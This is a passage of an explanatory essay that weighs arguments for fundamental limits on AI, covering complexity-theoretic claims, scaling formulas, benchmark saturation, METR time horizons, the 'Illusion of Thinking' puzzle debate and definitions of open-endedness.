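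The first premise is the weak one, because it has to connect arbitrary instances with the few questions that mathematicians actually ask. Dean and Naibo point out that special cases of a problem can be much easier than the problem as a whole. For instance, mathematicians had a quick test for whether a number of the form 2ᵐ − 1 is prime long before anyone found a fast method for all numbers. Open questions in mathematics may likewise be easier than arbitrary statements, or they may be harder. Rabin saw in 1974 that this mattered, but Dean and Naibo know of no systematic attempt to work it out.

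Until somebody does, the best evidence is that mathematicians have settled a great many of the questions they thought worth asking, with proofs that fit in an article or a book. That would be surprising if those questions were typically as hard as the worst case. It is weaker evidence about the questions that are still open, since mathematicians tend to settle the easier ones first.

### Three results by machine

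Dean and Naibo examine three open questions that computers helped to settle. The oldest concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins proposed a short list of axioms and asked whether every structure that satisfies them is a Boolean algebra. The mathematician Steve Winker later showed that the answer is yes if Robbins's axioms imply that "x or y" equals x for some x and y. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found such a pair, with a derivation of only 13 lines. The successful run took eight days and attempted 2,612,977 rewritings of terms, after several weeks of failed runs with other settings.

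The second question is about *Pythagorean triples*, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². If every whole number from 1 to n is coloured red or blue, must some triple be all one colour once n is large enough? In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues turned the question into SAT. Each number gets a variable, which is "yes" for red and "no" for blue, and each triple adds two rules: at least one of its numbers is red, and at least one is blue. Their solver found a colouring that satisfies all the rules for n = 7,824 and proved that none exists for n = 7,825, so the answer is yes.

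The second formula has 3,745 variables and therefore about 10¹¹²⁷ possible assignments. The solver solved it in about four years of processor time, spread over 800 cores, and the proof takes up 200 terabytes. This was far less computation than the worst case would require, but it was still a lot.

The third result involves a language model. Consider strings of eight digits, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A *cap set* is a collection of strings in which no three add up to a multiple of 3 in every position, so 00000000, 11111111 and 22222222 can't all belong to the same cap set. The largest known cap set had 496 strings until FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, found one with 512. FunSearch builds a collection by adding one string at a time, skipping any that would break this rule. A short "priority program" sets the order in which it tries the strings. The language model receives two priority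 programs that led to large cap sets and writes a third. Other software runs the new program, measures the resulting cap set and keeps the program if it did well. FunSearch repeated this about 2.5 million times.

Dean and Naibo make two claims about these successes. First, the methods are refinements of *brute-force search*. They generate and test candidates, use general techniques rather than facts about the subject, and go through more steps than a person could survey. Second, the statements have low *logical complexity*. Each can be written as "there is a number with property R", where a program can check whether any given number has R. (A program can code a colouring, a cap set or a derivation as a number.) Logicians call these Σ₁ statements. If one is true, trying 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually confirm it.

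Many famous conjectures, including Goldbach's, have the form "every number has property R", which logicians call Π₁. Trying numbers in turn can refute a Π₁ statement but can never prove it, because there are always more numbers to try. Dean and Naibo therefore thought that the successes so far were the kind one would expect, and that an automated solution to a high-profile problem might be a long way off.

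### The Riemann Hypothesis as a test case

The Riemann Hypothesis is a Π₁ statement. A version due to Jeffrey Lagarias makes this easy to see. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let Hₙ be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that, for every whole number n from 1 upwards,

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) × ln(Hₙ).

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so the inequality narrowly holds. A computer could check the inequality for the first trillion numbers, but that would not bring us closer to a proof.

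But the claim that the Riemann Hypothesis *has a proof* from the usual axioms is a Σ₁ statement, because it means that there is a list of formulas that a proof checker accepts. Levent Alpöge and Claude found such a list, and the checkers accepted it. Neither they nor the checkers had to try infinitely many values of n.

Dean and Naibo recognise this distinction, but it weakens their second claim. If the claim is about the mathematical statement itself, the Riemann proof is a counterexample. If it is about the statement that a proof exists, it is true of every proved theorem, so it can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones. The Robbins problem shows how easily one reading can be mistaken for the other. As Robbins posed it, the question is about all structures that satisfy his axioms, and it becomes a Σ₁ statement only when rephrased as a question about derivations. The cases still differ,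 because Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a derivation if Robbins's conjecture is true, whereas the Riemann Hypothesis might have been true and unprovable.

AlphaProof Nexus, another system from Google DeepMind, has a language model write proof steps in Lean. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, a proof checker tests each step, and its error messages go into the model's next attempt. The system costs a few hundred dollars a problem, and there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of just 100 characters in an alphabet of 50 symbols, so it can try only a minute fraction of the possible proofs. Nearly all the difficulty is in choosing which ones to try. FunSearch, similarly, needed 2.5 million attempts where there were about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ collections of strings. Dean and Naibo ask how such a small search can succeed and whether it was just luck, which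 calling the method "brute force" doesn't answer. A logician who commented on their work online pointed out that people looking for an idea are also doing a kind of brute-force search.

A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Fable, fits Dean and Naibo's claim about logical complexity but not their claim about method. The conjecture states that if a transformation given by polynomials passes a certain test, another set of polynomials can undo it. A computer can check a proposed counterexample, so the statement that one exists has low logical complexity. But Terence Tao wrote that this one was "highly unlikely to be located by brute force", according to benn in *Brute intelligence*.

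The Riemann proof is harder to classify by method. It was far too long for any person to survey, but International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude made technical advances that went beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics. The search used too much number theory to be blind to its subject.

Dean and Naibo's main conclusion, that AI won't substantially reduce the difficulty of settling open questions, now looks doubtful. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the collaboration with Claude took about six weeks to solve a problem that had been open for 167 years. That figure excludes the cost of computing and the earlier mathematics that Claude had learned from, and one proof doesn't establish a trend. Still, anyone who defends the conclusion has to explain why this problem was an exception.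 An unreleased version of Claude had earlier failed to solve the problem, though Anthropic reports that the attempt raised the proven minimum share of the relevant zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. The later proof shows that this failure didn't mean the problem was intractable for AI.

Later versions of the argument are more cautious. The 2024 preprint's abstract describes the automated methods as brute force and "capable of deciding only statements of low logical complexity". The abstract of the 2025 journal version, *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, drops that description and says only that the results "obtained thus far" don't count against the inherent difficulty of finding proofs. In a blog post about the paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, Dean and Naibo wrote that they knew of no significant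 open Π₁ question that automated methods had settled. They allowed that nothing in principle ruled out news the next day that something like brute force had solved a Millennium-style problem. They also promised a sequel on more recent systems, but they don't seem to have published a response to the Riemann proof yet.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The same post mentions theorems about the limits of *transformers*, the design behind nearly all current language models. To produce each word, a transformer passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, such as 100. Each layer works on all parts of the text at once. This makes the design fast, but the number of steps done one after another stays the same however long the text is.

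William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that in one pass a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, if its number of layers is fixed and the numbers inside it gain digits only slowly as the text gets longer. TC⁰ consists of problems that circuits can solve when their depth is fixed, however long the input, and their components can do things like take a majority vote.

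A ball is under one of five cups, and each shuffle in a list rearranges all five. The task is to work out where the ball ends up. The obvious method goes through the list in order, so a list ten times as long takes ten times as many successive steps. Cleverer methods combine neighbouring shuffles in parallel, but they still need more rounds as the list grows. Most complexity theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve this problem for lists of every length. If they are right, every transformer of this kind gets some long list wrong when it has to answer in one pass. Like the ceiling for SAT, this one rests on an unproved conjecture.

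The limit largely disappears if the model can write before it answers. It writes down where the ball is after each shuffle, so the next pass through its layers only has to combine one known position with one shuffle. A list of 1,000 shuffles then takes about 1,000 easy passes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that slightly generalised transformers can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of intermediate steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length. With unlimited steps and unlimited external memory, a suitable model could simulate any Turing machine. The model can also write a five-line program that tracks the ball and have a computer run it.

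So a theorem about a single pass doesn't carry over to an agent, or even to a chatbot that reasons in writing. Both still face the limits that apply to all computers. If P and NP differ, written reasoning of moderate length won't solve every SAT formula either. The positive results show that suitable numerical settings exist, but not that training will find them.

### Whether learning human-like cognition is intractable

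In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, so a machine could have it in principle. But they argue that nobody can produce such a machine by learning from data in any feasible amount of time.

They imagine an engineer under ideal conditions, with perfect data and any learning method she likes. Her task, roughly, is this:

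- She can draw samples of situations, each paired with behaviour that a person might show in it. The samples come from some probability distribution.
- She has to find a program, no longer than a given limit, that responds to new situations from the same distribution.
- The program's behaviour has to be of a kind people might show, more often than random guessing would achieve by some appreciable margin.

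The last requirement is very lenient, since the program only has to beat chance. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless prove that the task is intractable, assuming a standard conjecture close to P ≠ NP. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, which is to tell from samples whether a short program fits them perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than chance, given a promise that one of the two is true. A fast method for the engineer's task would solve this problem, because she could run it and check whether the resulting program beats chance. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are at best "decoys" that don't capture human cognition.

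Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution. The proof requires a learning method that works for every distribution the hard problem can produce. Human behaviour has a particular distribution, or at most a family of similar ones, and the proof does not show that the hard distributions resemble it.

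Guerzhoy is right, and the mistake is like concluding that a list of software packages must be hard to resolve because SAT is hard in general. The theorem shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but the conclusion requires every fast method to fail on the distribution of human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that learning remains hard when the samples come from people. Guerzhoy argues that they would need to define "human-like" exactly and account for each learning system's tendency to favour some patterns over others to show this. A system that favours the patterns in human behaviour may learn it quickly, even if it does badly on arbitrary data.

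The formal problem isn't specific to computers, so a child who had to learn behaviour from an arbitrary distribution would face the same theorem. Children do learn to behave like people, so either human behaviour is easier to learn than the worst case or children are born with a head start. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution supplied the head start and took hundreds of millions of years to do it. If so, experiments are needed to find out how much of it developers have to build in and how much a system can learn from text and other data.

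Learning human-like cognition may still be infeasible, even though the proof fails. Human behaviour may include parts that no practical method can learn from records of what people say and do, but nobody has proved that either.

### Computational irreducibility

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram makes a more general argument about computing time and answers the title's question with a firm no. His main example is a kind of program called a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells that a fixed rule updates over and over. In one called rule 30, each cell holds 0 or 1. A cell's new value is 1 if exactly one of the following is true: its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1. Starting from a single 1 among 0s, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111. The pattern soon looks random. Nobody knows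 a much quicker way to find the middle cell of the millionth row than working through the rows before it.

Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if there is no such shortcut. He thinks irreducibility is everywhere because of his Principle of Computational Equivalence, according to which the computations in nature, in our brains and in our machines are at most equivalent in sophistication. Scientists and AI systems therefore can't expect to predict nature by getting systematically ahead of it. Science is still possible because every irreducible process has "pockets of reducibility", aspects that we can predict with limited effort. Other rules are completely reducible. If a cell becomes 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ, the rows form a regular pattern of nested triangles, and a short calculation gives any cell in the millionth row directly.

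Wolfram also trained a neural network to predict a cellular automaton. It had 59 layers and about 800,000 numerical settings, and it learned from 32 million examples. Given the first part of a pattern, it continued the simple regions correctly but got the complicated ones only vaguely right. This is evidence about networks that have to guess the outcome, but little evidence about an agent that can run the rule, since, as Wolfram notes, a system that runs the rule predicts everything correctly by doing the full computation.

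Complexity theorists have proved that some computations have no large shortcut, but nobody has shown that rule 30 is one of them, let alone the weather or a living cell, so the argument isn't a proof. The Principle of Computational Equivalence is a hypothesis about the world. Still, it is reasonable to guess that some systems are too complicated for anybody to predict faster than they unfold.

If so, the limit applies to people as much as to machines. Wolfram says irreducibility prevents us from completely solving science "AI or not". "Solving science" here means answering every scientific question, which human scientists have never come close to doing, so his argument can't support the claim that AI will fall short of them. He expects AI to help find new pockets of reducibility, which is much of what scientists do already. Where there is no pocket, a scientist who wants the millionth row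 of rule 30 will also have to run the program. Wolfram leaves open whether the mathematics and science that people choose to study might lie entirely within such pockets, which is much the same gap as the one in Dean and Naibo's first premise.

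## Performance ceilings inferred from tests and trends

Neither complexity theory nor Wolfram's hypothesis settles how well AI systems will do on the problems people give them, so most predictions of a performance ceiling come from test scores and trends. To be testable, such a prediction has to state a measure, a level and a date, as well as the systems and resources it covers.

A claim that AI has a performance ceiling can be tested if it names a level and a date. "AI is hitting a wall" names neither, so no result can refute it. FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, allows more specific predictions. Suppose somebody had predicted in July 2025 that no AI system, at any cost, would score above 50 per cent on Tier 4, its hardest part, before 2027. The best score at the time was about 5 per cent. The prediction would have proved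 wrong in September 2026, when OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

### Why scores stop rising

When scores level off, there are at least four possible explanations:

- *A plateau.* The systems are approaching a level that they will never exceed.
- *A slowdown.* They are still improving, but less quickly than before.
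- *A cost limit.* They could do better with more money, computing or electricity than anybody will supply.
- *A measurement ceiling.* They have improved, but the test can't show it.

A few years of data may not be enough to distinguish a plateau from a slowdown. If a score rises by 8 points in the first year and the gain halves every year after that, gains of 8, 4, 2 and 1 add up to 15 points after four years, and the total never reaches 16. If the yearly gains are instead 8 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the total after four years is similar, at 16.7 points. But it reaches 28.8 after twenty years and will eventually pass any level.

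A cost limit is easier to detect because you can give the system a larger budget and see whether it does better. You can find a measurement ceiling by checking the answer key and adding harder tasks.

The shape of a performance curve depends on the scale used to measure performance. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that claims about "hitting the wall" need a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, like degrees on a thermometer. He thinks no measure of AI capability has such a scale. A percentage score has to level off near 100 however fast the systems improve, and the last few problems may be much harder than the rest. Scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

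### The scaling formula

Some people who expect a plateau point to a formula for how well language models predict text. A model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p were always one in seven, the loss would be ln 7, or about 1.95, and if p were always 1, the loss would be 0.

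*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced a model called Chinchilla and fitted this formula to the losses of more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the model's numerical settings) and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The other letters on the right are constants that the researchers fitted to the measured losses. The second term shrinks as models get bigger and the third shrinks as they train on more text, but E stays the same.

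Chinchilla itself has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports. The constants published in 2022 were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which give:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the paper's plots and found two mistakes. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the printed constants were rounded so much that they distorted the predictions. Their own fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. For the same model, it gives:

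L ≈ 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

The two predictions are close, but the floor moved from 1.69 to 1.82. Chinchilla's remaining room for improvement fell from about 0.25 to 0.16, or by more than a third. This is because nobody can measure E directly, so it is a guess about a model of infinite size with infinite training text. The formula is useful for deciding how to divide a computing budget between parameters and text, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that its advice on this holds up. It is less reliable for predicting losses. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions get worse the further they go beyond the computing budgets used to fit it.

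Even if E were known exactly, it would be a lower limit on prediction loss, not a limit on how well a model can perform tasks. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. If a stranger's letter begins "My sister's name is", no reader, however intelligent, can know whether the next word is "Anna" or "Ruth". E estimates how much of this uncertainty would remain for a perfect predictor. A model that reached this limit would predict the next line of a mathematician's proof as well as the preceding text allows, which would presumably take considerable mathematical ability.

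The floor also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different collection of web pages, and its constants imply a floor of about 1.87. OpenAI's recent models have losses under 0.8, far below these floors, but OpenAI measures those losses on computer code, which is easier to predict than prose.

Finally, the formula has no term for success on tasks, which a small improvement in prediction may increase a great deal. A model that gets each step of a calculation right 99 per cent of the time completes 1,000 steps without a mistake in about one of every 23,000 attempts. At 99.9 per cent, it succeeds in more than a third of attempts.

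### A flat curve that stopped being flat

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models, all measured on the same code from its own projects. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and 0.91 for GPT-4. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since then, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

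In these figures, the loss of base models nearly levelled off for a while, and at the end of 2025 a reader might reasonably have concluded that the models had reached a plateau. The loss later began to move again, and even while it was nearly flat it was a poor guide to performance on tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that the progress in those years came from later stages of training. According to figures in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, GPT-4 could complete programming tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, while GPT-5.2 could complete tasks that take about 6 hours.

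Raschka (2026) cites the new data in support of his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The data do support it, but they come from one company and one set of code. OpenAI attributes the faster decline mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also admits that nobody knows where the floor for this code is. Mint's *Explained* quotes him as expecting smaller gains near the floor to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Though this is a conjecture, it shows that a flattening loss curve could mean very different things.

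### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known recent argument for a ceiling is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They tested *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of increasing size. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did well on small puzzles, got worse on larger ones, and solved almost none beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write less working, although they had plenty of tokens left (Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000). Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

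One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, ordered by size with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 8,191 for thirteen.

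Critics objected that the models had to write out every move, so the test may have measured how much they could write. The objection holds for the largest puzzles. If a move takes about ten tokens, the solution for thirteen disks takes about 82,000, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. But the limit can't explain why the models began to fail at eight disks, where the moves take only about 2,550 tokens.

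Occasional slips explain the failures better, but not completely. A model that makes a mistake on 0.2 per cent of its moves solves five disks 94 per cent of the time, eight disks 60 per cent of the time and ten disks only 13 per cent of the time, so a small, constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse. However, Claude was nearly perfect on five disks and close to zero from eight disks on, whereas a model with a constant error rate that solves five disks 95 per cent of the time should still solve eight about 66 per cent of the time. A constant error rate also doesn't explain why Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten. The models failed at about the same number of disks even when Shojaee and colleagues gave them the method for solving the puzzle.

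The second criticism is that some versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution. In the puzzle, several actors, each with a (human) agent, have to cross a river. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless his own agent is there too. For four or more pairs, the boat holds three people. The critics were right about the puzzles with six or more pairs, none of which has a solution.

To see why, note that on any bank with an agent, each actor needs his own agent there, so the agents are at least as numerous as the actors. If both banks have agents, the numbers must therefore be equal on each. With six pairs, this leads to the following:

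1. The first crossing that takes agents away takes at most three, so at least three stay on the starting bank.
2. The boat has to return. To keep the numbers equal, it must bring back one agent and one actor, unless it brings back all the agents who have left. Either way, at least four agents are now on the starting bank.
3. Each later crossing from equal numbers can again take only one agent and one actor, so the same thing keeps happening.
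4. To take the last agents off the starting bank, the boat would have to carry at least four people. It holds three.

With more pairs, even more agents are left behind. Even a model that reasoned perfectly could not have solved these puzzles, and a fair marker would have given credit for answering "this is impossible". But Claude also failed the puzzle with three pairs and a boat that holds two, which can be solved in 11 moves. Its proposed solution typically broke the rules after about four moves.

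*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits the model Claude Opus with most of its writing, concludes that the results are useful for engineers but don't support claims about fundamental limits. It recommends checking that puzzles have solutions and accepting answers in other forms, such as a short program that prints all the moves for the Tower of Hanoi. The main text of the November 2025 version of the Apple paper doesn't name any critics, and its boat still holds three. It uses the 11-move failure to argue that length isn't the only difficulty, and suggests that the models may have seen few such puzzles in training.

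Both criticisms are right, but neither explains all the failures. The paper is good evidence that a few models from early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, exact routine without tools. It doesn't establish a barrier for reasoning models in general, since that would also require tests on later models and on agents that can run programs.

### Faulty and exhausted tests

Wrong answer keys limit scores just as unsolvable puzzles do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a correction in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42 per cent of the Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a perfect system would have scored 58 per cent. The errors therefore can't explain the early score of 5 per cent, and most of the rise since then reflects real improvement.

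GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of the 43 problems in the corrected Tier 4, a score of 97.6 per cent, and later solved the remaining one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98 per cent and calls the test "saturated", meaning that there is almost no room left for a higher score. Tier 4 can still show that a model is worse than Astra, but it can't show that a model is better.

A score can also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 places an AI system in game-like environments where it has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another one. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the second harness lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, while the standard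 one removes it after every move. The lower score is suitable for comparing models under equal conditions. The higher one is more relevant to what the model can do, because a real user would be unlikely to want its memory wiped between moves.

### Time horizons

Percentage scores cannot exceed 100, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined the *50 per cent time horizon* as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR first times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in programming. It then runs the model on the same tasks and estimates how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. If the model succeeds in half its attempts at tasks that take people two hours, its horizon is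 two hours.

Any particular set of tasks limits how long a horizon METR can measure, although the measure itself has no maximum. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people 8 hours or less. To find a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that are too hard for the model. Lee reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR's estimate of 12 hours had a range of 5 to 66 hours. The next record holder, Claude Mythos Preview, reached about 16 hours, and METR stated that it could not reliably measure anything higher with its existing tasks.

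Harder test tasks are expensive because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that if two people attempted each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, METR would have to pay specialists for 3,200 hours, which could easily cost more than a million dollars.

METR has since added longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The 16-hour limit was therefore a measurement ceiling.

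The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check couldn't rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

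### Limits on data, power and money

None of this shows that progress will continue. The scaling formula implies a limit for anyone who runs out of text. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants and 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss can't fall below about 1.89, however large the model is, and about 0.08 of that is due to the limited text. Developers can train on the same text several times, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text. After many more passes, further repetition stops helping. This limit applies to a given method and supply of text, and developers are trying to improve both.

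Power sets another limit. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so ten times the parameters and ten times the text need a hundred times the computing. If a training run used 100 megawatts, one a hundred times larger would need 10,000 megawatts for the same length of time, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. More efficient chips and methods, if invented, would reduce this figure. According to the loss formula, this hundredfold increase in computing would lower Chinchilla's loss from 1.97 to about 1.89.

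Using the models is also expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at customer prices, 62 per cent more than in September. If that monthly growth continued for a year, the figure would reach about $780,000 a day, so either the price or the growth will have to come down.

METR has tried to measure the budget beyond which an AI system is worse value than human experts. At this budget, which it calls the *expenditure horizon*, both achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People spend roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so above $3,300 it was better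 to hire people than to use any of the models. These horizons are cost limits for those models on one task.

*METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecasts that time horizons will grow more slowly from 2026 or 2027. Developers have increased the computing used for *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, much faster than their total computing. They can't do so for long once it takes up a large share of the total. METR's results show no sign of this slowdown so far, with horizons still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

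A METR report found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly thanks to help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR saw no bottleneck. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, along with other important evidence, from the published report, so outsiders can't check that conclusion. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that higher spending explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, the acceleration will weaken when spending growth slows.

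### Reliability and real work

A horizon at 50 per cent also overstates what people can safely delegate. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is about 16 hours at 50 per cent but only 4 hours at 80 per cent. A 50 per cent success rate may be good enough if someone can quickly check the results and discard the failures, but not when several tasks depend on each other. A model that does each of three tasks correctly half the time gets all three right only one time in eight.

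The gap widens on work from inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that the 80 per cent horizon on such tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from the usual tests are 33 to 41 times higher. Part of the difference comes from how people measure time, since other skilled programmers can take up to ten times as long on METR's tasks as an expert in the particular field. The remaining factor of three or four is probably because real work is less tidy than a test.

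From March to October, the share of OpenAI's own research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Earlier figures had looked like evidence of a plateau, and Ramez Naam's *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) interpreted those released by September as flat. The rate varies greatly with the kind of work: 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent for writing certain kinds of software. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The figures understate the progress if staff now hand over harder tasks, and overstate it if staff have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

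The best candidate for a lasting ceiling is work that nobody can check automatically. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure, which is easy for a program that has to pass a test but hard for a choice of research topic. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November results, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

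These results show a weakness of present models, but a low score on one date isn't a plateau. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was also close to zero in July 2025. METR could test whether judgement is different by repeating its test-design task with each new generation of models and with larger budgets. If its staff still rejected every design after several generations, while the same models kept improving at programming, that would be much stronger evidence of a ceiling.

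## Arguments that open-ended discovery cannot be mechanised

METR's staff found that none of the tests the models designed were useful, and only more experiments can show whether this weakness will last. Some philosophers and scientists think they can predict the outcome without experiments. They argue that no program, or at least no program of the present kind, can invent new questions and concepts.

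These arguments mix three kinds of premise. A *formal* premise has a proof. An *empirical* premise concerns how people, programs or physical things behave, so observations can count for or against it. A *philosophical* premise depends on what words like "concept" and "explanation" mean, or on a view of the mind that neither proof nor observation has settled.

### Two definitions of open-endedness

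Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness through an observer who watches what a system produces and tries to predict what it will produce next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error about product number T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

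- *Novelty.* However much the observer has seen, less predictable products are still to come. For every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- *Learnability.* Seeing more always helps. Whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

A television that shows random noise fails the first condition. Once the observer has learned that it is noise, no picture is harder to predict than any other. A television that somebody keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second condition. Every channel is a surprise, but the earlier ones don't help the observer predict the next.

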